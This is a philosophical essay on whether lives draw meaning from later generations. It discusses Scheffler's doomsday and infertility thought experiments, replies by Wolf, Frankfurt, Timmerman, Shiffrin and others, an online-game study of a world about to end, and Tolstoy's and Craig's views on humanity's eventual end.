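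Chang's equation helps show what lasting influence would require. If each person who uses the explanation passes it on to an average of one future teacher, it will eventually die out, like the surname. If the average is two, it has about an 80% chance of lasting. Nobody has measured this average for classroom explanations, and it must vary greatly. Hu Shi's claim that every word and deed is immortal assumes that no influence dies out. It seems more likely that most small influences disappear within a few retellings, that a few spread very widely, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will spread.

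### What this means for claims about legacy

These results most damage the hope of leaving a lasting personal trace. A woman who wants to live on physically in her descendants can reasonably think of her children and grandchildren, who will often resemble her. But by the tenth generation, more than half of her descendants will have none of her DNA, and the DNA that the others inherit from her will hardly distinguish her from anyone else. Having a larger family makes little difference to whether her line lasts. In Chang's model, a parent of two has a 96% chance of a lasting line and a parent of four has a 99.8% chance, so these numbers give little support to someone who thinks that reproduction is the purpose of life.

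Diotima's ranking of works above children needs qualifying too. A surviving work preserves far more of a particular person than descendants do, since a reader a thousand years later can still follow the author's reasoning sentence by sentence. But after that long, an ordinary parent is more likely to have descendants than an ordinary author is to have readers. Homer and Solon are poor evidence about ordinary authors, because choosing examples from the authors we still remember leaves out those whose works disappeared.

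The numbers are a much weaker objection to the idea that a life gains meaning from its part in something that continues. Apart from new mutations, all the DNA of future generations will come from people alive today, and everything those generations know will build on what people teach now. The teacher's part is small because so many others contribute. The objection that so small a part is not worth caring about is fair if she wanted future people to bear her mark. It has less force if she wanted children in the town to go on learning chemistry, because then it hardly matters how much of the lesson came from her.

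By these numbers, if humanity died out three hundred years after her death, few of the last people would have any of her DNA or know her name, even if everything had gone well until then. Her legacy would mainly lose the continuing population and the practice of teaching, to which she and millions of others had contributed.

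## Scheffler's argument that our values depend on later generations

If most of the teacher's legacy is a small part in something that continues without her, it matters how much she relies on that continuation while she is alive. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, thinks people rely on it far more than they notice. In *The Afterlife*, his two Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) argued that people can value much of what they do only because they expect others to live after them. He does not believe in a personal afterlife or any other kind except what he calls the "collective afterlife", the continued life of other people after one's own death.

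When Scheffler writes about what "we" care about, he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many there are. He is mainly concerned with people who do not expect to survive their own deaths. People who expect to go to heaven may react differently to the end of the world. PsyPost reports that in a study by the psychologist Uri Lifshin and colleagues, participants who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to end-of-the-world scenarios. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the limit Scheffler sets on his claims.

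He also means more by "valuing" something than thinking it is valuable. The teacher probably thinks Bulgarian folk music is valuable without valuing it herself, but she does value the school laboratory. When its roof leaks, she is upset, thinks the leak deserves that reaction, and treats it as a reason to write to the council. On Scheffler's account, valuing something normally includes believing it is valuable, tending to feel certain emotions about it, thinking those emotions are warranted, and being ready to act. So a project can come to matter less to someone in several ways. She may see less reason to pursue it, feel less about how it goes, or stop believing it is worthwhile.

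### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die, and to consider how knowing this would affect the rest of their lives. He admits that he has not explained how they know or whether anyone else does, and that guesses about such a strange situation are unreliable. Still, he thinks some reactions are easy to predict, and he draws three conclusions from them about what valuing is like.

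Scheffler says few people would be indifferent to an asteroid destroying the Earth after their death just because they wouldn't live to see it. So people care about more than their own experiences. One could object that they are upset only by the thought of the destruction, which is an experience they are having now. Scheffler answers that the thought would not upset them unless the destruction itself mattered to them.

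He also thinks that few people would work out whether the destruction was good or bad on balance. It would end all love and friendship, but also all torture, oppression and pain, and it isn't immediately obvious whether the loss would outweigh the benefit. People would be dismayed without working this out, which suggests that they do not care only about the best total outcome. Scheffler finds two other explanations implausible, though he doesn't argue against them: that people weigh the good and bad very fast, or that they think human existence so valuable that nothing could outweigh it.

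His other conclusion is that valuing something includes wanting it to last, which he thinks is close to being part of the concept of valuing. If a woman said she valued the town's last working mill but didn't mind whether the owner demolished it tomorrow, it would be hard to know what she meant. She can try to protect the mill while she is alive and leave money for its upkeep when she dies. Beyond that, she can only hope it survives, and the asteroid would take away that hope.

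Surveys provide a partial check on the first two of these predictions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 579 people in two American samples and one Chinese sample about humanity dying out within a hundred years. In each sample, between 66% and 70% called this bad and fewer than 10% called it good. On average, participants tended to think extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering, as Scheffler would expect. But between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, which is more than "few of us". Some of them may not care, while others may have weighed the good against the bad, which Scheffler thinks people would not do, and judged them equal. The researchers did not ask whether anyone would give up their work, which is the most important prediction for Scheffler's argument.

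### Projects that need a future

Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. The asteroid would make this research less worthwhile for two reasons. Today's research may lead to a cure only after the researchers are dead. A cure is also valuable mostly because it would help many people over a long time, so even one discovered tomorrow would do far less good. At least one of these reasons also applies to much other science and political activism. Scheffler's 2013 newspaper essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, adds an engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes, a carpenter who builds things to last, and a tycoon devoted to his own glory. Having children may be another example, since the parents would know that their children would outlive them by a month at most.

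People stop pursuing any goal once they know they can't reach it, so one might object that the example shows nothing interesting about later generations. Scheffler accepts the premise but thinks the objection misses what is surprising in the example. A sixty-year-old cancer researcher who expects no cure in her lifetime still works cheerfully. Her work would become pointless if everyone else were going to die, though her own death doesn't make it so. Ordinary reasoning about means and ends can explain why she would then stop, but only because her goal already lay beyond her own life.

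That answers the objection, but it also means the example proves only that people with long-range goals depend on later generations. Some people have few such goals, like the nurse on the night ward, who is trying to prevent bedsores this week.

Another objection is that many things, such as oxygen, are necessary for anything to matter to us, but nobody concludes that oxygen matters more to them than their own lives. Scheffler responds by imagining that a dietary mineral deficiency makes people lose interest in their work. They would want the mineral back, but they wouldn't see its absence as a reason to think their work pointless. They would see the approaching end of humanity as such a reason, and it would also matter to them in its own right.

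### Traditions and a place in the future

The asteroid would kill everyone the teacher loves who was still alive a month after her death. Scheffler thinks horror at this could hide people's other reactions, so he considers it separately. He asks why people want their friends and family to outlive them. They don't want those they love to die young, and whoever dies first is spared the grief. But he thinks they also want a future in which people would still know them. A woman who dies while her friendships are still going on can imagine picking up each one where it stopped. The future then seems to her "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers.

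Scheffler calls this having a "personalized" relation to the future. He argues that she is not making a mistake, though it may seem irrational because her friends will soon die too and nobody who remembers her will be left. She doesn't believe that she will survive or that her friends will live for ever. She finds a future with them in it less alien, and it's hard to say what would be wrong with that.

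Children play a special part in giving parents a place in the future, which Scheffler thinks is one reason losing a child is so terrible. But he deliberately does not make children central to his argument. People who are not someone's descendants, such as a friend, a niece or a former pupil, can also give her a place in the future. He expects readers to point out that evolution can explain why people want descendants, but he thinks this is beside the point. On his view, an adoptive mother is in the same position as any other parent, and the teacher's childless colleague has a place in the future as long as some people she cares about will outlive her.

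Friends and children outlive us by only a few decades, so people also rely on traditions. Scheffler defines these as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation. A member of an old choir can see herself as looking after its music for singers who haven't been born yet, and the choir's money, library and forty members can do more to keep that music going than she could alone. Nations and religious communities can do something similar. Most of their future members will never hear of her, but she can imagine being at home among them.

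This hope is less demanding than Diotima's, because it doesn't require any trace of the person, only that the choir go on singing. But most traditions end long before humanity does. The people who rebuilt the temple of Artemis at Ephesus presumably had the confidence that Scheffler describes and expected their descendants to worship there, but her cult has been gone for well over a thousand years.

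### The infertility scenario

Everything so far is compatible with the idea that people care only about particular friends, families and groups. To test this, Scheffler uses a case from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity is ending but everyone can live a normal life span. In the England of 2021, nobody has recorded a human birth anywhere for more than twenty-five years, and the last people born are growing old. If this prospect would still horrify us, the reason cannot be that our loved ones will die early. The only people missing are people who will never exist, so there is nobody in particular to grieve for. Scheffler grants that some of the horror might be about groups and traditions, which would die out too.

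James imagines most people sinking into apathy. Suicides rise after the public accepts that the infertility is permanent. The government promises freedom from boredom and opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex, in case anyone becomes fertile again. People lavish attention on dolls and pets. The protagonist, an Oxford don named Theo Faron, tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but pleasure now comes to him rarely and feels much like pain.

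Scheffler draws on James to extend his account of what would come to seem pointless. Projects with distant goals, such as cancer research, would seem pointless, as they do in the doomsday scenario. So would work that needs an audience, such as writing a novel. People who keep up a tradition, like the choir member, would know that the tradition was about to end. People who work for the future of a group, for example by reviving their people's language, would know that the group was about to end.

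Scheffler is less sure about the enjoyment and appreciation of things such as food, sex, literature and nature, none of which seems to need a future. He includes them because we think of them as parts of a good human life, and we may be assuming, without noticing, that a human life has a place in a long chain of generations. If so, a good dinner or an evening with *The Catcher in the Rye* might not mean the same to people who knew the chain was about to end. He expects people to disagree about this more than about cancer research.

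A novel isn't evidence of how people would behave, and Scheffler says that James's guesses have no special authority, except that she had thought seriously about the matter and needed her readers to find the story believable. Her story also removes today's children along with the people who would have lived after us. By 2021 the teacher would have had no pupils for years, and an empty classroom might be enough to make her feel useless, whatever she thought about the next century. In the doomsday scenario she still has pupils, but they will die early. So neither scenario isolates the absence of later generations. Scheffler's case rests on the judgement that people would be dismayed in both, and for the same reason.

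### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler's central claim, which he calls the "afterlife conjecture", is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many kinds of activity, no longer see reasons to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them. He finds this plausible and asks his audience to assume that it is true. The conjecture allows that some activities, such as eating dinner, might still seem worthwhile. He also thinks that people don't need to expect humanity to last for ever, only to survive for a long and indefinite time after them.

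Everyone now alive will be dead before long. People know this, and many are terrified of their own deaths, but world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it and most of us still think our work is worth doing. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages. The only difference is that no new people are born, and Scheffler argues that this would undermine our confidence in what we do. He draws the surprising conclusion that, in this respect, the existence of people we don't know, and who don't yet have any identity, matters more to us than our own survival or that of everyone we love.

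Scheffler's claim about how much humanity's future matters to us concerns only how far the value we see in other things depends on it. Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike*, takes him to be suggesting that this future is what matters to us most. But we can care more about something on which less depends. A footballer's whole career depends on there being a league, and she could carry on without any one of her teammates, but she would still give up the league to save a teammate's life.

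Scheffler thinks we would sometimes choose humanity's survival over our own. Given a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after him, and living longer as the only person left on earth, he would not hesitate to die sooner. But he admits that he wouldn't want to live alone even if the alternative were that everyone died, himself included, so his choice reflects a dislike of solitude at least as much as concern for later people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant in which you can live to old age in company, but humanity dies out when you die. Loneliness can't explain choosing an early death in this case, but concern for friends could, because they would otherwise die with you. A cleaner test is whether people in the infertile world would give up ten years of their lives so that there could be another generation. It is much less obvious what most people would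 choose.

Scheffler considers several ways of explaining the reaction without the surprising consequence. One is that disappointment may be crushing James's characters, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas everyone grows up knowing that they will die. If so, people who had always known they were the last generation would take it as calmly as we take our own mortality. Scheffler agrees that the shock would add something, since we would also be badly shaken if we had believed ourselves immortal and learned the truth in middle age. But he thinks that people who had always known they were the last would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

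He gives little support for this beyond finding the alternative hard to believe, and it is the weakest of his replies. People have adapted well to knowing that they will die, and they might also adapt to knowing that humanity will end. He could have strengthened his reply by pointing out that almost all the ways people cope with death rely on others who will still be alive, so the last generation could not simply adopt them. People write wills, put up memorials, teach their trades to apprentices and hope that their grandchildren will do well.

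Another explanation is purely selfish. The youngest people in an infertile world would have nobody to grow their food or nurse them in old age, and if that made them less willing to support their elders, everyone would be worse off. Scheffler thinks there is some truth in this, but he asks us to suppose that robots could look after the last people in comfort. If fear of a neglected old age were the whole explanation, people would then view the end of humanity as calmly as they view their own deaths, which he finds incredible. He also rejects the suggestion that people would merely be upset about "the end of society", because in this scenario the end of society is simply the fact that no new people will be born.

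According to Metz's *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (2016), Scheffler's main reason for his conclusion is that meaning in our lives depends on contributing to the well-being of later people. Metz bases the same conclusion on attachment to humanity instead. Attachment would better explain why a ninety-year-old woman who has finished contributing would still hate to learn that there will be no more children. Scheffler's remarks about being at home in the future seem closer to attachment than to contribution, so he may disagree with Metz less than Metz supposes.

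If Scheffler is right, people have a reason to protect the future besides moral duty. Discussions of climate change and nuclear weapons usually stress that later generations depend on us. He adds that we also depend on them, because we need them to exist for our own activities to keep their point, an idea he developed further in a later book. We can do something about their survival, unlike our own survival after death.

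### Losing confidence and losing value

The afterlife conjecture is about what people would think and feel. It would be a much stronger claim that their activities really would be worth less, and Scheffler separates the two with care. He distinguishes three theses:

- **Attitudinal:** many things matter to us only if we are confident that there will be a collective afterlife.
- **Evaluative:** those things are actually valuable only if there will be one.
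- **Justificatory:** we have good reason to attach importance to them only if there will be one.

The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. People's likely reaction to the drug that falsely assures them of humanity's future suggests that they also accept the evaluative thesis, but they could be wrong. Scheffler acknowledges that the last generation might lose confidence in activities that were as valuable as ever.

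Scheffler thinks this would be an odd thing to say about cancer research, or about work to secure a community's future, because these aim at results that would never come. He is undecided about intellectual work. Suppose a historian in the infertile world abandons his planned research on Bulgarian military history. He may be making a mistake, since the battles happened as they did and he could still find out why. Or he may have discovered that his research got its value from its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler sees some appeal in both descriptions and is tempted by the second.

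Scheffler also allows that some things would go on mattering. Severe pain would be as bad as ever, and people would want relief from it. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance and might even gain some, although friends might lose heart in the other interests they usually share. People would still care whether humanity had a future, since otherwise they would have nothing to despair about. News of the end would not make it pointless to put a hotel on a Monopoly board, because doing so never had a point outside the game. But he suspects that people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, and they might stop enjoying them if little else mattered.

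These exceptions make it harder to infer the evaluative thesis from the attitudinal one. Pain relief and friendship keep their value because they are good for people alive now, and so are many of the activities Scheffler thinks would lose their appeal. A teacher in the doomsday scenario would still have thirty pupils who wanted to know why salt dissolves. If she stopped caring whether they found out, the attitudinal thesis would be true of her, but her indifference wouldn't show that the lesson had become worthless. The lesson would lose whatever value it had for people her pupils might later have taught. That loss must be far greater for cancer research than for a chemistry lesson.

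Scheffler's critics have mostly focused on the difference between how people would react to humanity's end and how they should. For example, a historian of Bulgaria who lost heart could be wrong to think the work no longer mattered. The review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews singles out Wolf's reply for asking how people should react, and *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) also takes up that question.

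## Whether the last generation could lead meaningful lives

Scheffler published his lectures in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and the book's editor, Niko Kolodny. Some critics answer that the absence of later generations needn't spoil anyone's work or friendships. Others think people's dismay at that prospect is really about something else.

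Few philosophers in this debate take an all-or-nothing position. As Altshuler (2020) points out in *The Significance of Future Generations*, Scheffler allows that many activities might keep their value. Scheffler and his critics mostly disagree about how many would, and how much value would remain.

### Activities that people value for their own sake

Frankfurt objected that people value many things at least partly for their own sake. Oxford University Press's *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions on his essay, mentions music, friendship and creative activity. Solving a chess problem is another example, since the pleasure is complete when the solver finds the mate. Frankfurt also thought that painting a marvellous picture could satisfy the painter enormously, even if nobody would be alive to admire it after the asteroid struck.

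Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that valuing a thing is different from valuing the work of making more of it. A philosopher could still believe that philosophy is worthwhile in itself but see no point in writing any. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island before anyone finds it, and doubts that Frankfurt would write a response to Scheffler. Writing is hard work, and much of the satisfaction comes from doing it for readers.

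But the island has no readers, whereas the infertile world would begin with billions. Altshuler anticipates this objection and replies that a writer needs lasting approval, since her work might otherwise only have suited a fad. He also agrees with Scheffler that creative work gets some of its value from being part of a continuing conversation. But in the infertile world that conversation could last another eighty years or more, and few novels have readers for that long. Candia and colleagues found that attention to most cultural works drops within a few years or decades. An ordinary novelist would therefore lose very few readers. The loss would be large for the rare writer whose books people would still have read in five hundred years, and for anyone who keeps writing because she hopes to be that writer.

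In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman describes an artwork that would have no later audience even if humanity survived. Alice is carving an elaborate ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it afterwards. While she is carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so it is hard to see why her work would be worth less. Scheffler could reply that she also belongs to a tradition of sculpture that will now die out. That might make her sad, but her guests would still get everything she had meant to give them.

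### A doctor, a novelist and a parent

Suppose a doctor, a novelist and a parent, all aged forty, learn that no more children will be born. We can sort their activities by how much the purpose of each depends on people who will now never exist.

| | Keeps its point | Keeps some of it | Loses its point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | Setting a broken leg | Training young doctors | Starting a study that will take a century |
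| **Novelist** | Enjoying other people's books | Writing a novel | Leaving her papers to future scholars |
| **Parent** | Comforting a child after a nightmare | Teaching him the family's language | Saving for grandchildren |

Most of the doctor's work still matters. Her students will never train another generation, but the world will need them badly, because the youngest people alive will all grow old at about the same time. Any research she does loses more of its value, though a dementia treatment that arrived in thirty years would still help many people.

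How much the novelist loses depends on whom she writes for. She loses very little if she wants to make her sister laugh and sell enough copies to pay the rent. But if she has put up with bad reviews for twenty years because she trusts later readers to see that the reviewers were wrong, she has lost what kept her going.

Nearly everything the parent does on an ordinary weekday is still worth doing. His son can still use the family's language with his cousins all his life, though no one will speak it after them. But the parent now also worries that his son may be among the last people on earth, with nobody younger to nurse him. This makes the child's prospects worse, but the care he gets now is no less worthwhile. If anything, the parent has more reason to see that his son grows up resourceful and has close friends.

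Scheffler also suggested, more ambitiously, that even ordinary pleasures might depend on our seeing a human life as one stage in a long chain of generations. The table covers only what each activity is for, so it doesn't rule this out. But anyone who thinks comforting a frightened child would lose its value needs to explain what the child would be missing.

Someone who had hoped to become a parent is much worse off. Timmerman notes that people turn down jobs, save money and choose partners with children in mind, and these sacrifices would have been for nothing. They could try to adopt, but they would compete for a fixed number of children, and within eighteen years there would be none left to raise. If Brighouse and Swift are right that no other relationship offers what raising a child does, many of these people would lack something they could not fully replace.

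### Whether people should recover from the news

Wolf accepts that the news would disorient people at first, but she sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports. She discusses Alvy Singer, the schoolboy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. On Scheffler's view, Alvy would have a point if the world were going to end in about eighty years. Wolf thinks he would still have time to learn something and use it. She thinks people in an infertile world could go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other. They might even feel a new solidarity with strangers, since everyone would be in the same situation.

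A natural reaction can still be a poor guide to what is worth doing. A widower may understandably neglect his garden for a year after his wife dies, even though growing tomatoes would have been as worthwhile as ever. Wolf asks whether the last generation's activities would likewise remain worthwhile even if people lost interest in them, and it is hard to see why those in the first column of the table would not.

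How people would actually react still matters, because on Wolf's own theory of meaning, lasting despair would make their lives less meaningful, no matter how much worthwhile work remained.

According to Altshuler, Scheffler is doubtful about relationships because people value them partly through a sense of how they fit into a good life, and that sense could change drastically if there were no later generations. Perhaps it could, but the man who nurses his mother hardly needs a view about what makes a good life to bring her water when she is thirsty. More and more people would need this kind of help as the last generation aged, so Wolf's argument is strongest when it concerns care.

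An essay in The Point is more pessimistic. It compares the last generation with the passengers on United Flight 93, who fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001 although they were probably going to die. The essay suggests that the passengers had it easier in one sense, because the lives of other and future people still mattered to them. But members of the last generation would also have other people to live for, in most cases for decades. The comparison fits only the last few people alive, and eventually the one who outlives the rest. That person's life might well be bleak, but so would the life of a castaway who knew that humanity was flourishing elsewhere, so loneliness would explain most of the bleakness.

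### Replacing what is lost

Timmerman goes further than Wolf. He argues that most people could make up for whatever value their lives had lost, so the end of humanity need not be bad for them overall. He limits this claim to cases where people have many years left, society does not collapse, and the population when they hear the news is about the same size as today's.

He first observes that most jobs mainly benefit people already alive. New kinds of worthwhile work would also appear, such as counselling people in despair and helping those whose careers had lost their point. People would no longer need to make sacrifices for later generations. Above all, over a billion people live in extreme poverty by the figures he uses, and helping them would be as valuable as ever. A cancer researcher who switched to fighting poverty might do more good than before. Another scientist would probably have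 taken her place in the laboratory, but too few people are willing to give time and money to fight poverty.

The end of sacrifices gives Timmerman's case the least support. He admits that burning more petrol and flying to more resorts would make people more comfortable without necessarily giving their lives more meaning. He also assumes that no sentient life will remain after the last human dies. If animals survived us, people would still have reason to look after the planet. Altshuler observes that saving the African rhinoceros from human destruction would be pointless in the doomsday scenario but might become more urgent in the infertility scenario, because the last generation could finish the project.

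The argument from poverty is better, though it supports a slightly different conclusion. If the researcher could have done more good all along by changing careers, the end of humanity would not create that opportunity but only push her to take it. Timmerman thinks this is enough. In his example, a family studies art for years before a trip to the Louvre, but the museum burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had otherwise. The fire was good for them overall, even though they could have chosen the better holiday from the start.

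Timmerman thinks the last generation would be right to lament its situation even if nobody's life went worse, just as the family were right to be sorry about the Louvre. One reason is impartial. If astronomers expected intelligent life to appear on a distant planet and thrive for hundreds of millions of years, then learned that a black hole would destroy the planet first, no one now alive would be worse off. Indifference would still be the wrong response, because the universe would contain much less good than people had reason to expect. The other reason is personal. People build their identities around things they expect, such as having children or teaching them, and it makes sense to mourn those things even when something equally good takes their place.

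This explains much of why Scheffler's scenarios are disturbing without implying that life in them would be empty. The explanation works best for people in the first decades. Timmerman concedes that the number of worthwhile projects would shrink with the population, and someone who hears the news at eighty has little time to take up a new one.

One could also reply that people's values would adjust. The Epicureans thought a good life consisted of modest pleasures, freedom from fear and the company of friends, and the Stoics aimed at virtue, which a person could practise on any day. Neither ideal requires descendants. Scheffler's conjecture concerns the values he and people like him hold now, so it could be true of them even if people who grew up in an infertile world learned to live well by different standards.

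### What people would be dismayed about

Shiffrin mostly agrees with Scheffler but explains the dismay differently. According to a reader's notes on her essay, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she points out that some valuable things need to end and that values change over time, which people can find hard without despairing. Doomsday is different because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons", and so would the practice of valuing things and acting on reasons. She would find it less troubling if other rational beings came after us and appreciated what we had valued.

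We can test Shiffrin's explanation by supposing that everyone had freely agreed, for an excellent reason, to have no more children. The ending would no longer be arbitrary, and people might well feel calmer about it, but a study that needed a century to finish would be just as useless. Her account seems to explain the horror of the infertility scenario better than it explains why particular projects would lose their point.

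She also says that we would be shaken to discover that aliens had created us very recently and planted false evidence of a human past, but less shaken than if we learned that we had no future. This helps Scheffler, because it suggests that people want to belong to a long history and particularly want that history to continue.

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that the values Scheffler appeals to are needed to explain dismay at humanity's end. Someone who thinks only experiences have value could be dismayed because the last people would grieve, see their projects fail, and miss the good experiences a longer history might have given them. Cholbi argues that people who care only about consequences, or who have no special wish to preserve what they value, have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues.

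He traces the disagreement to two attitudes to time. For Scheffler, our personal values make sense partly because time is scarce and moves from past to future. On the other view, which Cholbi describes, time is only a medium in which good things can happen. If so, a happy childhood or a good chemistry lesson in the final century is worth as much as one in any other, and extinction is bad because there will be no more of them. But if value depends partly on an activity's place in a continuing history, the same lesson could be worth less because of when it happened.

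### Whether people really want their own survival

Scheffler thought our reaction to the infertile world shows that, in one respect, the existence of strangers who live after us matters more to us than our own survival. But Timmerman reports that Kolodny and Frankfurt both thought these concerns, if Scheffler was right about them, looked egoistic rather than altruistic.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that the comparison is faulty. People in the infertile world lose both their own future and their successors. Hiller compares this to crossing a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges but no water. A traveller who lost the apples could survive on the oranges, but losing both would be fatal. That doesn't make the oranges more valuable than the apples, since the traveller could also have survived on the apples alone. Similarly, people may cope with their own deaths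 because others will live on, and they might also cope with having no successors if they could live on indefinitely. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would prefer to live on indefinitely without successors if they could.

Altshuler also objects to the comparison, arguing that people accept death calmly because they chose their projects knowing they would die. People who believed they were immortal might have set out to record the death of every star, and they would presumably be devastated to learn that they had only eighty years. So our calm doesn't show that our own survival matters little to us.

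Altshuler then makes the stronger claim that concern for the collective afterlife is largely concern for one's own survival. He relies on Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree, so that a person partly survives in her influence on others, but only while there are people to respond to it. He adds that even if Parfit was wrong about survival, people's wish to leave traces suggests that they care about survival in this way.

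This fits the novelist who writes for posterity, but it fits the old choir member less well because she wants the music to continue among singers who will owe her almost nothing. Altshuler allows that people may have other reasons to care about those who come after them. If he is right about most people, the last generation loses less than Scheffler thought. Most personal traces fade within a few generations anyway, so an ordinary person in the infertile world would lose only a faint and fairly brief kind of survival.

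### Evidence from a game that was about to end

Kolodny wrote in the book's introduction that the inquiry had only just begun. Peter Stone, who quoted the remark in a 2014 review for *Metapsychology*, doubted that it would get much further. He argued that nobody has lived in a world without a collective afterlife, so there is no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about such a world, including his own. Scheffler's evidence is also informal. In his newspaper essay, he appealed to the reactions of most people he had discussed the question with.

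Even as a story, James's novel gives Scheffler mixed support. Hiller notes that society in the book breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age. The 2006 film version ends with a birth, but the fighting continues.

In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) used an online game as a small-scale substitute for a world about to end. They analysed about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did in a test version of ArcheAge, a Korean fantasy game in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. The test ran for about eleven weeks in the winter of 2011–12, after which the company deleted every character and all their property.

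The researchers found no general breakdown of behaviour. The share of their game money that players spent stayed fairly steady from the fourth week and may have fallen slightly, although the researchers had expected free spending near the end, when the money was about to become worthless. The game penalises killing a character of one's own race as murder. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in roughly the last third of the test, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. Players sent each other more messages and formed more groups, and their public chat became slightly more cheerful. But they did less to improve their characters, completing far fewer quests and making much less effort to reach higher levels.

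This pattern fits the views of both Scheffler and Wolf. Players lost interest in work that would benefit them only later, and spent more of their time with one another. The pattern also bears on Scheffler's claim that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start. The testers presumably knew when they joined that the company would delete everything, yet they spent weeks developing characters and building houses, and gave up only when the end was close.

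Kang and colleagues call the game an imperfect model of the end of the world, and its limits are severe. The players lost their characters but kept their lives and friends, and they could look forward to the finished game. People who quit early were more likely to turn to antisocial behaviour such as killing other players, so the good behaviour in the final weeks may partly reflect who was left. Some players may have stopped doing quests because they had already done the best ones.

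Hiller thinks philosophers should work with social scientists on these questions. Economists have found that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and psychologists have studied "generativity", a concern for those who come after us that tends to deepen later in life. Neither literature tests Scheffler's conjecture. Researchers could test it more directly by asking people to list what they had done in the past week, describing the infertility scenario to half of them, and then asking everyone which activities they would continue and which they thought worth continuing. The second question would separate a loss of motivation from a loss of confidence in an activity's value. Even then, people's predictions about themselves might be wrong.

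### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow people of what is now Montana survived the loss of their way of life, which is close to the reverse of the infertility scenario. In the late nineteenth century they moved onto a reservation and had to give up hunting buffalo. Near the end of his life, in the late 1920s, their chief Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened."

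Lear (2006), in *Radical Hope*, asks what Plenty Coups could have meant, since a great deal did happen to the Crow on the reservation. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, also carried by Normale News, Lear sets aside an obvious answer, that Plenty Coups was depressed. He looks instead to the standards by which the Crow had judged their lives. *When the buffalo went away*, an essay on the book, describes the coup stick, which a warrior planted in the ground to show that he would win there or die. Warriors also earned honour by striking an enemy without killing him, or by stealing horses from his camp at night. After the United States government banned fighting between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but it no longer counted as an act of courage, and in that sense nothing he did could be an event in a Crow life.

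The case supports Scheffler's view that people's values depend on conditions they rarely notice. But it also shows that later generations are not enough. Plenty Coups could expect Crow children to be born long after his death, yet he felt that history had stopped. He also needed a continuing practice in which his actions made sense. Many such practices would survive for decades in the infertile world, where doctors would still treat patients and choirs would still sing. In this respect, the last generation could be better off than the Crow were.

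We shouldn't conclude too much from one remark by an old man, especially since the Crow had also suffered from disease, poverty and the loss of most of their land. But Lear is chiefly interested in how people ought to live through such a loss, much as Wolf asks how they ought to respond to Scheffler's scenarios. He finds an answer in Plenty Coups, who encouraged young Crow to go to school and learn what white Americans knew. Lear calls this attitude radical hope. Someone with radical hope hopes that a good life will again be possible, even though he can't yet describe it because his only ideas of a good life belong to the world he has lost.

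Plenty Coups could leave it to later Crow to discover what the new life would be, but the last generation would have to discover it for themselves. Its youngest members would have most of a century to do so.

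## Whether humanity's eventual end already undermines meaning

Some generation will be the last. The sun will eventually make the earth too hot to live on, and moving to other stars would only postpone the end, because the universe will run out of usable energy. If the chemistry teacher would have reason to lose heart on learning that humanity had eighty years left, it isn't obvious why she doesn't have reason to already. Her book, her descendants and the teaching of chemistry will all end either way.

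### Tolstoy and Craig

Leo Tolstoy came to this question by thinking about his own death. In *A Confession* (1884), he describes how, before he was fifty, he could no longer see why he should do anything. He had a good marriage, children, fame and a large estate. But while planning how to manage his land, he would ask himself what would follow once he had it all, and when he imagined becoming more famous than Shakespeare, he could not say what good that would do. Sooner or later he would die and people would forget his affairs, so he asked why he should make any effort.

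Tolstoy compares himself to a traveller in an Eastern fable. A beast has chased the traveller into a dry well with a dragon at the bottom, and he hangs from a twig that two mice are gnawing through. He sees drops of honey on the leaves and licks them. The two drops that distracted Tolstoy longest were his family and his writing, but in the end neither tasted sweet. His wife and children would die too, and he could only hide this from them or lead them to the same despair. His books and any memory of them would perish. Legacy did not comfort him because it only passed his problem on to other mortals, much as in the regress of having children so that they can have children.

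William Lane Craig, an American philosopher who defends Christianity, extends this reasoning to the whole species. In *The Absurdity of Life Without God*, he argues that if there is no God, humanity is "a doomed race in a dying universe", and it makes no ultimate difference whether it ever existed. In that case, he says, the scientist's discoveries, the doctor's research and the diplomat's work for peace all come to nothing. Craig allows that a life can be important relative to other events, for instance by influencing someone. But he thinks those events will come to nothing too, so influencing them can't give a life ultimate meaning.

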